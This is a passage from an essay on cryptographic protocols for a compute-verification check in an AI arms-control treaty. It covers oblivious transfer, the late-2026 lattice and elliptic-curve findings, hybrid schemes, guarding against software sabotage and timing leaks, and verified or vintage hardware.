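1. The third country picks random bits r₀, r₁ and d. It gives r₀ and r₁ to A, and gives B the bit d and whichever of r₀ and r₁ has the number d. It then drops out.
2. B sends A the bit e = b XOR d.
3. A sends back two bits, 0 XOR r_e and a XOR r_(1−e).
4. B takes the first bit if b is 0 and the second if b is 1, and XORs it with its own r_d. The result is a AND b.

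The states exchange only three bits. A doesn't know d, so it learns nothing from e, and B lacks the random bit that masks the message it didn't choose. No future computer could extract more from a recording of the exchange. The weak point is the third country, which could betray either state by giving that state's random bits to the other. It could also hand out bits that don't match, but the states could catch this by requesting hundreds of sets and revealing most of them to each other as a test. A full protocol would also have to stop B from misreporting the result to A. The method suits a check this small, though no published treaty design seems to use it.

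### The lattice results of 30 November

A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, so states that want decades of secrecy would probably choose post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. Much of it uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns speed up the computation.

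On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of structured blocks, as roughly

n^(O(log n))

where n is the size of each block. This grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, and at that size the new attack is much worse than the old ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) jokes that an attacker would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

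NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Ryan (2026) was slightly more cautious, writing in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

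In a compute check, the results matter only for oblivious transfers and signatures that use structured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks some of the other findings strengthen the case for using them. Cryptographers have known how to build oblivious transfer from unstructured lattices since 2008. It is slower, but fast enough for a check that needs between one and a few hundred transfers.

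### The discoveries that nobody has published

Two days later, the NSA (2026), America's signals-intelligence agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

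The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that he wouldn't name the algorithms. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they would not publish their methods and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

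Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. The NSA gave operators a list of unapproved algorithms to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, and concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that the curve P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word.

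If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects the most convenient tools for a compute check.

| Part of the protocol | Lattice results of 30 November | Unpublished discoveries, if they affect 256-bit curves |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled tables using AES | No effect | No effect |
| Oblivious transfer on 256-bit curves | No effect | Could expose the garbler's total, even from old recordings |
| Oblivious transfer on structured lattices | Weaker in theory against quantum computers | No effect |
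| Commitments made with a hash | No effect | No effect |
| Commitments gᵐ × hʳ on 256-bit curves, and proofs about them | No effect | Totals stay hidden, but the owner could falsify them |
| Signatures on meter readings | Weaker in theory if they use ML-DSA | Forgeries, if they use 256-bit curves |

The last row could be the most expensive to repair, because a meter inside a chip may have a signature method that nobody can change, while states can replace the software for a quarterly check between checks. The NSA gives the same warning about firmware signatures and the security keys that manufacturers build into hardware. A treaty meter should therefore use post-quantum signatures from the start or be cheap enough to replace.

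### When one side may know of an attack

These events also create a political problem because American companies, the US government and at least one ally have the details. If the United States offered a protocol on P-256, a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to refuse, and might distrust P-384 too, since the NSA recommends it. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. American negotiators would also have doubts about a Chinese cipher.

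States would have a precedent for suspecting the cryptography. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual EC DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. In 2007 researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output, and NIST withdrew it in 2014. The constant c in oblivious transfer carries a similar risk, so the states would have to generate it together.

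CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. The two states could use hybrids to avoid having to agree on whom to trust. A could encrypt each table entry twice with separate keys, once with AES and once with SM4, China's national cipher. That would double the length of the labels and bring the tables for 175 gates to about 11 kilobytes. A could also split each label into two random shares and send one by a transfer based on elliptic curves and the other by a transfer based on unstructured lattices. B would need both shares, so A's total would stay secret as long as either method remained secure. B's choice would be exposed if either transfer failed to hide it, so both should be of the kind that hides it permanently.

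Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. A hybrid, which also uses a classical algorithm, would spare the states from relying on them alone. It would add code, and so more places for mistakes, but that seems worthwhile for a check this small.

### Separate machines, one agreed circuit

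Each state runs its own program on its own computers, so a back door in B's machine doesn't expose A. But the two states must agree on every gate in the circuit. A standard comparison uses about three XOR gates for each AND gate, so the whole check has roughly 700 gates and would fit on 14 pages at one gate per line. Each state could generate the list from the treaty text with its own software and compare hashes with the other. They couldn't test every possible pair of 87-bit totals, but they could use the kind of software chip designers routinely use to prove that two circuits always give the same output. Comparing two numbers is an easy case for such software.

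The greatest danger to each state is sabotage of its own software. Protocol messages consist mostly of random-looking strings, which can easily hide data. In a plain garbled circuit, A sends B 87 labels of 16 bytes for its own total, or 1,392 bytes. If B's spies have altered A's program, the program could use encrypted secrets as the labels, leaking more than 40 encryption keys of 256 bits in a single run. The protocol would still finish normally and give the right answer.

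A could guard against this by generating all of its randomness from one short seed, made by combining the output of several unrelated devices. A second computer, running separately written software, would recompute every message from the seed and release it only if the two versions matched. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) instead proposes placing a device between the computer and the outside world to re-randomise outgoing messages so that hidden data doesn't survive.

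Timing can also leak information. A garbled circuit takes the same number of steps whatever the totals are, but the programs that load the logs and prepare the proofs might not. A sabotaged machine could also send secret data by delaying its replies. If a reply can arrive in any of 16 distinguishable time slots, its timing can carry up to four bits. Sending every message at a scheduled second removes most of this leakage, and the added delay hardly matters for a check that happens four times a year.

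### Machine-checked proofs and simpler machines

A mathematical proof can show, within its assumptions, that a program never leaks, which testing can't do. *A Fast and Verified Software Stack for Secure Function Evaluation* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of Yao's protocol with a computer-checked security proof, and a compiler that turns C programs into circuits, with a proof that each circuit computes what its program does. The system's speed was competitive with that of unverified software.

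The 2017 proof covers only semi-honest parties, which is not enough for two rival states. In *Computer-Aided Proofs for Multiparty Computation with Active Security*, Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues (2018) checked a proof of security against malicious parties, but for a protocol that needs an honest majority. Authenticated garbling would need its own proof. Such proofs also leave out timing and the hardware. Both states would have to accept the proof-checking program too, but this is less difficult because each could write its own checker and run it on the same proof.

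Arms control researchers have often preferred to make the machine simpler. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a warhead-measuring device built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so inspectors can check them one by one. Its designers also had no reason to plan a back door, because nobody then expected it to be used to verify a treaty.

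A compliance check could probably run on similar hardware. Evaluating 175 gates takes about 350 AES operations. If each operation took 20,000 clock cycles, such a chip running at a million cycles a second would evaluate the gates in seven seconds. The public-key arithmetic for 87 oblivious transfers would take much longer, which is another reason to enter one bit instead of a whole total. The three-bit method with a third country needs no public-key arithmetic, and an official could do it by hand.

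The check's simplicity would also help politicians defend the treaty. Few legislators could follow a proof about floating-point rounding in a training run, but their advisers could explain a one-gate check in an afternoon. But most of the complexity, and most of the places where a state could hide an attack, are in the meters, commitments and proofs behind each bit.
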